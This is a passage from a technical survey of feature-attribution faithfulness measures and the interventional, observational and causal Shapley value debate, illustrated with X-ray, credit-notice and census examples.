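| Infidelity, one patch hidden | 0 | 0.02 | Occlusion |
| Infidelity, two patches hidden | 0.12 | 0.06 | Shapley |
| Faithfulness correlation, groups of one | 1 | 0.84 | Occlusion |
| Faithfulness correlation, groups of two | 0.19 | 0.69 | Shapley |
| Comprehensiveness of the top patch | 0.6 | 0.4 | Occlusion |
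| Sufficiency of the top patch | 1.0 | 0.6 | Shapley |

With *k* = 2, both maps select the lesion and the token, and this selection scores perfectly on both of DeYoung and colleagues' measures. Selecting the whole image would also score perfectly, so comparisons only make sense between selections of the same size.

### Comparing explanations across inputs

All of these measures alter the input. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, compare unaltered inputs instead. In one of their examples, a classifier names the biome in a photograph and justifies "savannah" with "contains a zebra". Consistency is the probability that another photograph with the same explanation gets the same label. Sufficiency is the probability that another photograph containing a zebra gets the same label, even if its own explanation is something else,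 such as "contains a baobab tree". In symbols,

consistency at *x* = P( *f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*), given that *e*(*x*′) = *e*(*x*) )

sufficiency at *x* = P( *f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*), given that *e*(*x*) is true of *x*′ )

where *f* now returns a label, *e* returns an explanation, and *x*′ comes from the inputs that the classifier will meet in use. Higher is better for both. This sufficiency is a different quantity from DeYoung and colleagues' measure of the same name, which hides features and looks at a single input.

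Both probabilities depend on the population. Dasgupta and colleagues remark that an explanation of an animal recogniser could reasonably ignore marsupials in North America but not in Australia. They also split census records into two populations with different shares of high earners. A method that explains predictions with simple rules had the highest consistency in one population (0.93), and SHAP had the highest in the other (0.89). A good result on one population therefore doesn't validate a method for another.

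Real inputs avoid the artificial look of masked images, but they allow a feature to get credit just because it appears alongside one the classifier uses. If every photograph of a zebra also shows dry grass, and the classifier uses only the grass, "contains a zebra" would still have perfect sufficiency.

Consistency can also mislead because a map can reveal the score without showing which pixels produced it. SHAP is perfectly consistent, because its attributions add up to the score minus a fixed constant, so two inputs with identical attributions must have identical scores. But a method that put that whole amount on the top-left pixel and zero everywhere else would be just as consistent.

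Consistency is also hard to measure when explanations rarely repeat. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that two explainers can give the same explanations on every finite sample even though one has perfect consistency and the other 0.5. They estimated SHAP's consistency on the census data at 0.02, although the theoretical value is 1. Treating similar attributions as the same raised the estimate to as high as 0.95. Heatmaps of photographs almost never repeat, so their measured consistency would depend heavily on which ones the tester counts as the same.

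### What axioms guarantee

Instead of testing finished maps, we might choose a method whose mathematics guarantees good behaviour. An axiom, in this field, is a property that a method has by construction for every classifier. One is completeness, which requires the attributions to add up to the score minus the baseline score. Another, the null-player axiom, gives zero credit to a feature that never makes a difference:

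if *v*(*S* with *i*) = *v*(*S*) for every set *S*, then φᵢ = 0

These properties rule out few maps and don't guarantee accuracy. Completeness is a single equation, and in the X-ray example any three numbers that add up to 1 satisfy it, including (0, 0, 1), which gives all the credit to the marker. Yeh and colleagues show that completeness is equivalent to zero infidelity when the only change tested is replacing the whole input with the baseline. With three patches, there are seven ways to hide at least one, and completeness guarantees that the map correctly predicts the change in the classifier's output only when all three are hidden.

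The null-player axiom rules out no heatmap in this example, because the score depends on all three patches. Its converse doesn't hold either, since a patch given 0 can still affect the score. Occlusion gives the marker 0, but the marker decides whether the lesion counts when the token is hidden. The axiom applies to *v*, the scores after removal, so what it implies about the classifier depends on the removal rule.

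Two maps can satisfy completeness for the same classifier and input but look very different. Sarpong and Commey give the example of *f* = *x*₁*x*₂ at the input (1, 1). With a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients returns (1/2, 1/2). With a baseline of (1, 0), it returns (0, 1), because only the second feature changes between baseline and input. Each map is correct for its baseline, but a reader needs to know the baseline to interpret either one.

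A map can also satisfy completeness when its individual numbers are badly wrong. KernelSHAP forces its attributions to add up exactly, so a map based on far too few masked images is still complete. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) give an even simpler example, a map that gives every pixel the same value. This map can satisfy completeness, changes smoothly with the input, and is the same for any two networks that compute the same function. Tomsett and colleagues conclude that fidelity, their word for faithfulness, "cannot be established axiomatically".

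A large enough set of axioms determines a map completely, as with Shapley values once *v* is fixed. But the resulting map doesn't necessarily answer the reader's question, as shown earlier by the two-patch AND and OR classifiers, which have the same Shapley map.

### A common form for the measures

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, write eight measures in a single form. Whoever designs a measure decides which inputs to compare with the original, what response from the classifier counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. In symbols,

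Faith(*e*) = *A* [ ℓ(ω) ], with ω drawn from ν

where *e* is the explanation, ν is the distribution of comparisons, ℓ assesses the classifier's response to each comparison ω, and *A* aggregates the assessments, usually by averaging.

| Measure | Comparison input | Favourable response | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | A random change of a chosen kind | The score changes by the forecast amount | Average |
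| Faithfulness correlation | A random group of fixed size set to baseline | The score falls in proportion to the group's attributions | Correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | The selection removed | The score falls | None needed, one comparison |
| Sufficiency | Only the selection kept | The score stays high | None needed, one comparison |

Shanklin and colleagues divide the eight measures into three groups. In the correspondence group, the attributions should match or track changes in the score. This group includes infidelity and faithfulness correlation. In the dependence group, disturbing the highlighted features should move the score. This group includes comprehensiveness, as well as a measure that removes features in ranked order and averages the drops in score, and one that adds noise to the top-ranked features. In the third group, retained support and invariance, the highlighted features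 should be enough to keep the score up, or disturbing the other features should not change it. This group includes sufficiency and the insertion test, which restores pixels to a blurred image in ranked order.

The scheme leaves out tests that retrain the classifier. Dasgupta and colleagues' measures are also not among the eight. Their sufficiency would fit easily, as a comparison with other inputs for which the explanation holds. Consistency is harder to fit because the tester must explain other inputs to find those with matching explanations. This requires extra runs of the classifier, but the scheme doesn't allow running it to choose comparisons.

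Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of infidelity, comprehensiveness and sufficiency can rank a pair of explanations in opposite orders. Their proof uses a classifier that gives a score of 20 when all four of its features are present. Removing only feature 1, 2, 3 or 4 lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 or 1, respectively. Dividing everything by 20 would turn the scores into probabilities. They calculate infidelity over those four removals, and comprehensiveness and sufficiency using each explanation's top two features.

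| Attribution | Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each of the three attributions is the best on one measure. The first perfectly predicts the effect of removing any single feature, but the classifier scores only 1 out of 20 when given just the two features that attribution ranks highest. This happens even though adding a feature never lowers the classifier's score.

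### Alterations the model was trained to handle

So far, nothing has limited which alterations are fair. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, include such a limit in their definition of faithfulness. They define it relative to a model, a family of interventions (ways of altering the input or the model's internal state) and a tolerance ξ. An attribution is faithful if it meets two conditions:

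- **Agreement.** The change that the attribution predicts for each intervention is within ξ of the change that actually occurs.
- **Validity.** The model was trained on such interventions, or explicitly regularised to handle them.

Agreement resembles infidelity, except that an accurate prediction for one intervention can't make up for a bad prediction for another. In the X-ray example, suppose the interventions hide one patch at a time and ξ is 0.1. The occlusion map passes, and the Shapley map fails because it is off by 0.2 for the lesion. If the interventions can hide any set of patches and ξ is 0.5, the Shapley map passes because its worst error is 0.4, and the occlusion map fails because its worst error is 0.6. As with infidelity, the result depends on which interventions are allowed.

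The validity condition exists because a model may react to the masking itself, in which case the change in its score doesn't show what the missing feature contributed. Madsen and colleagues trained their language model, Steerling-8B, to fill in masked words, so masked words are a normal input for it. By their standard, a heatmap for a classifier trained only on whole photographs can't be faithful with respect to masking with grey squares, even if it accurately predicts how the squares change the score.

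This seems too strict as a general definition. A map that correctly predicts how grey squares change the score is accurate about the classifier, even if few people care about grey squares. Two classifiers can also give identical scores for every input when only one of them was trained with masks. The validity condition would then allow a map to be faithful to only one of them. This conflicts with implementation invariance, the axiom that such classifiers must have the same attributions. The condition is better seen as a requirement for a particular claim. If a reader takes the map to show what happens when the lesion is absent, the test has to use something the classifier treats as absence.

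### One requirement or several?

Shanklin and colleagues argue that the measures all reflect a single, incomplete requirement, that an explanation be accurate about the model's behaviour. The requirement is incomplete because a heatmap doesn't come with a specific claim about that behaviour. Someone has to supply the claim, and different purposes call for different claims. They contrast this account with two others, that the measures reflect rival ideas of what faithfulness is, and that they are imperfect instruments for measuring the same quantity.

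Experiments suggest that the measures track different things. Tomsett and colleagues trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, and applied four attribution methods. They assessed the maps with a single-pixel version of faithfulness correlation and with a test that removes the most important pixels first. Across images, the correlation between the two sets of results ranged from 0.00 to 0.34, depending on the attribution method. They concluded that the measures did not necessarily capture the same concept, but cautioned that testing one network on one task isn't enough to establish this in general.

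They also ran the removal test in reverse, removing the least important pixels first, so that a small fall in the score is good. For SHAP, the falls in the two tests had a correlation of 0.77, so a map that did well on an image in the first test tended to do badly on it in the reverse test. One likely reason is that some images' scores collapse whichever pixels are removed first. If so, these tests partly measure how sensitive the image is to losing any pixels, rather than how good the map is.

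Weak correlations between scores don't establish that the scores measure different quantities, because noisy measurements of a single quantity would also correlate weakly. But in the three-patch and four-feature worked examples, every score is computed exactly, without sampling, and the rankings still reverse. Shanklin and colleagues are therefore right that measurement error can't fully explain the disagreement.

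However, the line between what a heatmap claims and how that claim is measured isn't always clear. Tomsett and colleagues ran the same test with removed pixels replaced by either the dataset average or random colours, and the two sets of results correlated at only 0.58 to 0.77 for the four methods. Shanklin and colleagues accept that a removal rule may be a technical detail or part of what the explanation claims, depending on the setting.

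Shanklin and colleagues make a weaker case against rival ideas of faithfulness. They note that all eight measures judge an explanation by the classifier's scores on the original and altered inputs. But their scheme admits only measures that do this, so the measures agree partly because of how they were selected. The two pneumonia networks discussed earlier have identical outputs, though one shuts off its lesion detector whenever it sees the token. All eight measures give a map the same result for both networks. Someone who thinks a faithful map must reflect the computation inside the network disagrees about what faithfulness is, not just about the details. Shanklin and colleagues mention this kind of view and limit their conclusion to the measures they study.

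The two positions are compatible for measures of input-output behaviour. These measures track different things because "accurate about the model" doesn't specify which claim about the model a map must get right. A map with good comprehensiveness and poor sufficiency is right about one claim and wrong about another, and averaging the two results would hide which. Tomsett and colleagues recommend using several measures, which is sensible if researchers report each result with the claim it tests.

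### Reasons for refusing credit

A setting can narrow the choice, as US credit law does. A lender that turns down an applicant must give the principal reasons, and the official interpretation of the rules requires these to "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". In effect, the law requires a faithful explanation, though as a short list rather than a heatmap.

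Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a procedure for writing these notices. It groups related features into factors, such as credit history, and calculates each factor's Shapley value relative to the profile of an approved applicant. The notice then names the factors with the largest values. Shanklin and colleagues prove that, for notices of a fixed length, this procedure selects the notice that scores highest on a variant of faithfulness correlation.

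A lender has good reasons to choose a reference profile close to that of someone who only just qualified. Notices explain why the lender refused an application instead of approving it, and they are also meant to help applicants see where they fell short. One of the selection methods suggested in the official interpretation compares the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score. The bank's procedure allows such a reference, but its published illustration uses a much stronger profile, at the favourable 75th percentile on every predictor.

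The credit setting is less helpful when factors act together. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high utilization (use of available credit) together raise the log-odds of default by 4, but neither has an effect alone. Delinquency and credit inquiries independently add 3 and 2.5, and these are also their Shapley values. History and utilization split their joint effect and get 2 each, so a notice with two reasons names delinquency and inquiries. Yet correcting the utilization figure alone would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either named factor. If that figure were a reporting error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

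Comprehensiveness and sufficiency also rank the pairs differently here. Resetting delinquency and inquiries to the reference values lowers the log-odds by 5.5, while resetting delinquency and utilization lowers them by 7, so the second pair is better on comprehensiveness. Delinquency and inquiries are the best pair on sufficiency, because on their own they raise the log-odds by 5.5 of the total 9.5. Comprehensiveness is the better measure for helping applicants find errors, because a factor's score includes everything that would disappear if the factor were corrected.

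Ranking factors by their individual effects wouldn't always work, though. Suppose the penalty of 4 applied when either history or utilization was poor. As with the OR classifier, neither would appear to matter for an applicant with both problems. The rules forbid leaving out a principal reason, but they don't specify how to rank factors that act jointly, so a lender has to justify its ranking on other grounds.

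## Does interventional or observational importance show what the classifier uses?

Some perturbation methods, such as KernelSHAP, replace the features they remove with values from other examples in a dataset. A method can draw these values without regard to the features it has kept, or draw only values that normally occur with them. The parts of an image are nearly always related, so the two choices can produce very different maps of the same classifier. Researchers have argued since 2019 about which choice shows what the classifier uses.

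### Two ways to fill the gap

Let *x*_S be the actual values of the kept features, and let *X*_rest be random values for the others. The interventional version of the score *v*(*S*) is

*v*_int(*S*) = E[ *f*(*x*_S, *X*_rest) ], with *X*_rest drawn independently of *x*_S

and the observational version is

*v*_obs(*S*) = E[ *f*(*X*) | *X*_S = *x*_S ]

For an X-ray, the interventional version keeps some patches, fills in the rest from another X-ray chosen at random, and averages the classifier's score over many of these composites. The observational version averages the score over X-rays that match the original in the kept patches. Exact matches rarely exist, so a second model has to estimate what the rest of a matching X-ray would look like.

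The two versions agree when the features are independent. Both are weighted averages of *f*(*x*_S, *r*) over the possible values *r* of the missing features. The interventional weights are P(*X*_rest = *r*), and the observational weights are P(*X*_rest = *r* | *X*_S = *x*_S). Independence makes these probabilities equal, so both versions give the same *v*(*S*) for every set *S*, and any attribution computed from *v* is also the same.

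Researchers also call interventional importance marginal or off-manifold, and observational importance conditional or on-manifold. The manifold is the set of realistic inputs, and composites often fall outside it.

The dispute arose because Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the observational version, but their KernelSHAP program assumes that features are independent and so computes the interventional one. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, treated this as an error to correct. They argued that *v*(*S*) should represent the prediction when only the features in *S* are known, and that the observational average estimates that prediction with the least squared error. They proposed four ways to estimate this average, such as fitting a multivariate normal distribution to the data or giving more weight to training examples that resemble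 the input on the kept features. Later that year, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argued that the interventional version, which KernelSHAP used as a supposed approximation, is the right quantity.

### Credit for a feature the classifier ignores

Janzing and colleagues use an example with two features that are always equal, both 0 half the time and 1 half the time. The classifier returns the first feature, so *f* = *x*₁. At the input (1, 1), the scores are as follows.

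| Features kept | Interventional score | Observational score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| *x*₁ | 1 | 1 |
| *x*₂ | 1/2 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The versions differ only when *x*₂ alone is kept. The interventional version draws *x*₁ afresh, as 0 or 1 with equal probability. The observational version sets *x*₁ to 1 because *x*₁ always equals *x*₂.

Shapley values average each feature's contribution over the two orders in which the features can return. In the interventional version, *x*₁ adds 1/2 whether it comes first or second and *x*₂ adds nothing, so the attribution is (1/2, 0). In the observational version, whichever feature comes first adds 1/2 and the other adds nothing, so the attribution is (1/4, 1/4), and *x*₂ gets half the credit even though the program never reads it.

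A weaker relationship has a similar effect. Suppose the features follow a standard normal distribution with a correlation of 0.8, and again *f* = *x*₁. At (1, 1), keeping *x*₁ gives a score of 1 and keeping nothing gives 0, in both versions. Keeping only *x*₂ gives 0 in the interventional version and 0.8 in the observational one, because the average value of *x*₁ among inputs with *x*₂ = 1 is 0.8. The interventional attribution is therefore (1, 0). The observational attribution is

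φ₁ = ½ · [ (1 − 0) + (1 − 0.8) ] = 0.6

φ₂ = ½ · [ (0.8 − 0) + (1 − 1) ] = 0.4

Observational values can also be non-zero when the score equals its average over all inputs and there seems to be nothing to explain. At the input (0, 1), the score and its average are both 0. The interventional attribution is (0, 0), but the observational one is (−0.4, 0.4) because knowing that *x*₂ is 1 raises the expected score to 0.8, and then learning that *x*₁ is 0 brings it back to 0.

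Janzing and colleagues point out that the null-player axiom permits this credit, despite the apparent violation, because keeping *x*₂ changes *v*_obs. But someone who reads "SHAP gives irrelevant features zero" in a software manual probably takes "irrelevant" to mean irrelevant to *f*.

### The program's inputs and the world's features

Janzing and colleagues base their argument on the difference between the features of a real object and the numbers fed to a program. These normally match, but an experimenter can change the numbers without changing the object. For example, editing the hospital token out of an X-ray file does not change which hospital the patient is in.

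When we ask which inputs led to a score, we are asking about the program. Its inputs cause its output, and they do not cause each other, whatever the relations between the corresponding things in the world. If an experimenter sets the inputs in *S* to chosen values, the other inputs keep their usual joint distribution. The average output under this intervention is

E[ output | do(*X*_S = *x*_S) ] = E[ *f*(*x*_S, *X*_rest) ]

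where "do" is the causality researcher Judea Pearl's notation for setting a variable instead of observing it. The right-hand side is the interventional score. No knowledge of causal relations in the world is needed to compute it.

Observing a feature's value is different from setting it. If two features share a hidden cause, seeing a high value of one is evidence that the other is high too. The resulting change in the expected output is partly due to the second feature, but the first feature's observational score includes all of it.

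Janzing and colleagues also tested both versions on linear models, using simulated data and smartphone motion recordings. They took the correct attribution of feature *j* to be its coefficient times the difference between its value and its average, and the interventional values came closer. But interventional Shapley values for a linear model exactly equal this product, so they were bound to come closer. Aas and colleagues instead define the true Shapley values as the observational ones, which favors observational estimators. In their simulations, KernelSHAP does well when features are independent but falls behind their own estimators as correlation rises. Both sets of experiments measure how well software computes a chosen definition, so they can't be used to decide which definition to choose.

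The causal argument is more persuasive than the experiments. If "uses" means that the program's output depends on an input, a method that credits *x*₂ in the copy example is wrong. But people may sometimes want to know something other than what the output depends on.

### True to the model or true to the data

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice between interventional and observational values depends on the application. They associate interventional values with being true to the model, which means reflecting how a particular function turns inputs into outputs. They associate observational values with being true to the data, which means reflecting which features carry information about the outcome, even if the function uses only some of them. They illustrate the difference with three experiments.

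The first experiment used health survey records of 25,535 people to predict death within five years. The linear model received age, income, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body-mass index. Body-mass index had zero interventional importance, but it had some observational importance because it is correlated with the features the model did receive. Adding it to the list of features being explained therefore reduced the observational importance of the other four, even though the model was the same.

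In the second experiment, a logistic regression predicted whether borrowers on a lending website would default. Chen and colleagues ranked each applicant's features by interventional and by observational Shapley values, then followed each ranking, setting up to ten features to their averages one at a time. The predicted log-odds of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This ranking helps find which features to change to lower the prediction, but its advantage here was guaranteed because the log-odds are linear in the features. A feature's interventional value therefore equals how much the log-odds fall when that feature is set to its average. The experiment also changes only the numbers given to the model, whereas a real applicant who paid off a debt might change several of them at once.

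The third experiment best supports using observational values. Chen and colleagues used measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients to simulate a drug response as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise. They then fitted a lasso model, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the others. Ranking genes by observational values recovered more of the 40 true causes than ranking by interventional values, because a true cause still got credit when the lasso had picked a correlated gene instead. A biologist deciding which genes to test next would prefer the observational ranking, though it would be misleading as an account of the lasso model.

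Even for finding the true genes, changing the model worked about as well as changing the explanation. Interventional values also identified more true genes when the model was an elastic net, a form of regression that spreads its coefficients over correlated features. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while preparing the observational calculation took six hours.

The copy example shows how much the observational version discards about the model. Here are three classifiers that give the same score on every input that occurs, with their attributions at (1, 1).

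| Classifier | Interventional | Observational |
|---|---|---|
| *x*₁ | (1/2, 0) | (1/4, 1/4) |
| *x*₂ | (0, 1/2) | (1/4, 1/4) |
| (*x*₁ + *x*₂)/2 | (1/4, 1/4) | (1/4, 1/4) |

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) show in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* that this holds in general. Any two models that agree on all realistic inputs get the same observational values. As a model's predictions approach the true probabilities of the labels, *v*_obs(*S*) approaches the probability of the label given the features in *S*, which does not depend on how the model works. They checked this on survey data about drug use by training a separate random forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of ten features. The average gain in accuracy from adding a feature closely matched its observational value for a single forest trained on all ten.

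Frye and colleagues consider this an advantage, and it is one for studying the data, but it is a serious limitation for checking a medical classifier. If lesions and hospital tokens always appeared together in the training hospitals, a classifier that reads the lesion and one that reads the token would get the same observational map. The difference between them matters even though they give the same answers in the training hospitals, because they would give different answers at a new hospital. Finding such problems in advance is a main reason for making heatmaps.

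### Inputs that cannot exist

Interventional values have a different weakness: calculating them involves mixing features from different data points, which can produce unrealistic inputs. Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, gives the example of a model whose features include age and possession of a driver's licence. Mixing different people's features creates licensed drivers under 16. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, describe a dataset in which the third feature is the product of the first two, a relationship that nearly every mixed input violates. Frye and colleagues show images that combine pixels from two handwritten digits and hardly look like digits.

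Training does little to constrain what a model does with such inputs, yet the model's scores on them enter the attribution. In the copy example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) never occur. Suppose a classifier returns the shared value on the two real inputs but returns −3 for (1, 0) and 1 for (0, 1). At (1, 1), keeping *x*₁ alone gives an average of −1, and keeping *x*₂ alone gives 1. The interventional values are then −0.75 for *x*₁ and 1.25 for *x*₂, although the classifier never behaves oddly on real data.

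These values are correct about the program, as Janzing and colleagues would say, but they are a poor guide to why this input got a score of 1. Kumar and colleagues also describe how this weakness can be used to deceive. Other researchers built models whose outputs are discriminatory on real records but not on the composites that KernelSHAP creates, so the explanation makes the models look fair.

Frye and colleagues tried to show that the errors are common. They simulated data with 20 features that normally all cluster around the same value, either 0 or 1. In the 1% of cases that were outliers, the first five features clustered around the opposite value. An outlier detector called an isolation forest separated the two kinds perfectly. They counted an explanation of an outlier as wrong unless the first five features got the five largest values. Interventional explanations were wrong about a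 quarter of the time with the least noise and two-thirds of the time with the most, while observational explanations were wrong far less often. The interventional explanations went wrong because a composite of a normal case near 0 and one near 1 is itself an outlier, so the method was comparing the real outlier with outliers it had created.

This is evidence of a real problem, but the standard of correctness again comes from the data. The first five features made the case unusual, but a detector can reach perfect accuracy without relying on them equally. A fairer test would use a detector whose internal rule is known.

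Rozenfeld regards impossible inputs as a practical problem of sparse data and poor extrapolation, which better methods could reduce. Kumar and colleagues call it inherently misleading to intervene on features and then apply a model trained on a different distribution. The severity of the problem surely depends on the model. A linear model extrapolates predictably, while a deep network can react to the visible joins in a composite image. Experiments on images have measured substantial damage.

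### Detecting reliance through a proxy

For auditors, the most important argument for observational values concerns sensitive attributes. A lender might remove race from its model but keep postcodes, which can carry much of the same information. An interventional explanation would then give race zero importance because it isn't an input to the model, even if the decisions are closely correlated with race.

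Frye and colleagues show how a developer can hide this dependence. If sex can be calculated from the other features, the developer can replace the sex input with that calculation. The new model gives the same predictions for real people but has no input for sex, so its interventional value for sex is exactly zero.

They tested a milder version on US census records. A neural network used 13 features to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. They trained it further with a penalty for changing its output when the recorded sex was flipped. The new network matched the original's predictions for over 98.5% of people and was just as accurate. Its interventional value for sex fell to zero, but its observational value for sex stayed close to the original's.

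An auditor who looked only at the interventional value would wrongly conclude that the change had made the predictions fairer. But the observational value doesn't show that a model is reconstructing sex either. Body-mass index got credit in the mortality model because it was correlated with features that the model used for good reason. Similarly, a positive value for sex shows only that sex is informative about the output. The model could be inferring sex, or it could be using working hours, which differ on average between men and women.

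An auditor can get part of this information without Shapley values. If sex is the first feature added back, its observational contribution is the average score for people of that sex minus the average score for everyone, and the auditor can compare those averages directly. Chen and colleagues note that ordinary correlation analysis can also find proxies. For an image, a heatmap often cannot mark the sensitive attribute as a patch, so the auditor would have to add it as an extra feature, as Chen and colleagues did with body-mass index.

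### Duplicates change the answer

Kumar and colleagues conclude that choosing between interventional and observational values is a "catch-22". Observational values are hard to estimate, and they depend on which features the person making the explanation chooses to list.

Suppose *A* and *B* are independent coin flips and the classifier returns 1 only if both are 1. At (1, 1), *A* and *B* each get an importance of 3/8 in both versions. If we add a feature *C* that always equals *B*, the classifier's scores don't change because it doesn't read *C*.

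| Version | *A* | *B* | *C* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 3/8 | 3/8 | 0 |
| Observational | 5/12 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

In the observational version, *A* goes from being as important as *B* to being two and a half times as important. *B* and *C* together get 1/3 of the credit, less than *B*'s original 3/8. If *B* were a protected attribute and *C* a harmless-looking copy, two fairness audits of the same classifier could report different importances for *B* because one listed *C*.

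Neighbouring pixels in an image are nearly copies of each other, so the observational credit for a region depends on how finely it is divided. Interventional values also change when features are regrouped, but not when someone adds a feature that the classifier ignores.

### Causal Shapley values

Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, propose a third version. It also uses interventions, but on the features in the world instead of the program's inputs:

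*v*_causal(*S*) = E[ *f*(*X*) | do(*X*_S = *x*_S) ], where setting a feature also changes whatever it causes

Suppose a model receives the season and the temperature as inputs but uses only the temperature to predict bicycle rentals. Causal Shapley values still give the season some credit because it affects the temperature. Interventional values give the same explanation for two 13°C days, one in autumn and one in winter. Causal values give the temperature more credit on the winter day, when 13°C is unusually warm.

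The answer depends on what causes what. The correlated pair from above, with *f* = *x*₁ at (1, 1) and a correlation of 0.8, gives these results:

| Relation in the world | Interventional | Observational | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x*₂ causes *x*₁ | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.6, 0.4) |
| *x*₁ causes *x*₂ | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.4) | (1, 0) |
| A third factor causes both | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.4) | (1, 0) |

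Only the causal version distinguishes these cases. Observational values give *x*₂ the same credit whether or not changing it would affect *x*₁. An asymmetric variant restores causes before their effects instead of averaging over all orders. If *x*₂ causes *x*₁, this variant gives all the shared credit to *x*₂, the root cause, and the values are (0.2, 0.8).

Rozenfeld uses the asymmetric variant to criticise observational values. If *x*₁ comes first, the attribution is (1, 0), and if *x*₂ comes first, it is (0.2, 0.8). The observational attribution is the average of the two, (0.6, 0.4). Rozenfeld concludes that observational values treat a correlation as causation in both directions. This is a good objection to interpreting observational values causally, but a weaker one against Frye and colleagues, who present them as measuring the information in each feature.

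Heskes and colleagues also split each value into a direct part, which comes from feeding the feature to the model, and an indirect part, which comes from what the feature implies about the other features. The same split works for observational values. In the copy example, the 1/4 given to *x*₂ is entirely indirect. Reporting the two parts separately would remove much of the confusion, because a feature the model does not use always has a direct part of zero.

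Causal values can be computed only if someone supplies the causal relations, and newer variants require more of this knowledge. *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) assigns credit to each arrow in a causal diagram, which separates a feature's direct influence on the output from its influence through another feature. This requires a diagram of all the features, which few people could draw for an X-ray.

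For images, causal Shapley values may add little. Patches of a photograph are generally related because the same scene, camera or hospital produced them (the third row of the table), not because one patch causes another. In that case, setting one patch doesn't change the distribution of the others, so causal Shapley values reduce to interventional ones.

### What the choice means for a heatmap

In image work, researchers usually make this choice implicitly when they pick a removal rule. Pasting in patches from other images is the interventional version. Sarpong and Commey treat a fixed replacement, such as grey or black, as the limiting case in which the replacement distribution is a single value. Inpainting, in which a generative model fills the removed region with content that fits its surroundings, only approximates the observational version, because each inpainted image is one sample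 instead of an average and the model may have learned the wrong distribution.

Inpainting changes the question being asked, which people often don't notice when they choose it for its natural-looking results. The two hospital systems studied by Zech and colleagues, with pneumonia rates of 34.2% and 1.2%, can illustrate this. Suppose that half the X-rays come from each, that every pneumonia patient has a visible lesion and nobody else does, and that a classifier ignores lesions and returns 1 if the token is from the first hospital and 0 otherwise. For a patient from the first hospital who has a lesion, knowing only about the lesion raises the probability that the X-ray came from that hospital from 0.5 to 0.342/(0.342 + 0.012), or about 0.97.

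| Attribution | Token | Lesion |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley, interventional | 0.50 | 0 |
| Shapley, observational | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| Occlusion, interventional | 0.50 | 0 |
| Occlusion, observational | 0.03 | 0 |

The observational Shapley map gives the ignored lesion nearly as much credit as the token the classifier uses. Occlusion with a perfect inpainter produces a map that is close to blank, even at the token. When the token is hidden, the inpainter almost always draws the same token back in, because the visible lesion indicates that the image came from the first hospital. The classifier's score therefore barely changes.

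Frye and colleagues tested the observational version on handwritten digits with two estimators. The first, a generative model, fills in missing pixels. The second, a surrogate network, was trained to predict the classifier's output from partly hidden images and needed about a tenth as many runs of the classifier. The observational maps showed the pen strokes clearly, while the interventional ones were fainter and more scattered. When each method was used to predict the classifier's output on a full image from part of it, the mean squared error was 0.045 for composites, 0.026 for the generative model and 0.012 for the surrogate.

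The clearer strokes are evidence of plausibility. The lower error shows that the surrogate estimates *v*_obs better, since *v*_obs minimises this error by definition, but it doesn't show that the maps are more faithful. The surrogate is also a second model to train for each classifier, and its mistakes appear in the heatmap as if they were facts about the original classifier.

Sometimes a replacement can be both realistic and independent of the rest of the image. DeGrave and colleagues did this by swapping laterality markers between COVID-positive and COVID-negative X-rays. Each edited film still had an ordinary marker, but the marker no longer matched the collection the film came from. Chen and colleagues suggest generalizing this by describing the input with underlying factors that vary independently, then perturbing those factors. Interventional and observational importance agree when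 the factors are independent, and changing one factor needn't produce an impossible input. However, finding such factors for photographs is much harder than swapping markers on X-rays.

Interventional importance is the better starting point for a heatmap meant to show what a classifier uses, because it can separate a token from a lesion that usually accompanies it. Its values are trustworthy only if the classifier responds sensibly to the altered images. Observational importance is more useful for finding which parts of an image carry information about the score.

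### Defaults, error bars and analysts

Many users make this choice without knowing it. Gnasso (2026), in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, notes that recent releases of TreeSHAP, a fast version of SHAP for models built from decision trees, use interventional values by default. Sarpong and Commey point out that KernelSHAP does too, and they ask researchers to report which version they used. TreeSHAP also has a "path-dependent" option that estimates observational scores from the training examples in each branch. This option is a weak substitute because it gives no credit to features the trees don't use, as Kumar and colleagues explain, and because Frye and colleagues found that it roughly followed the interventional values on the drug-use data.

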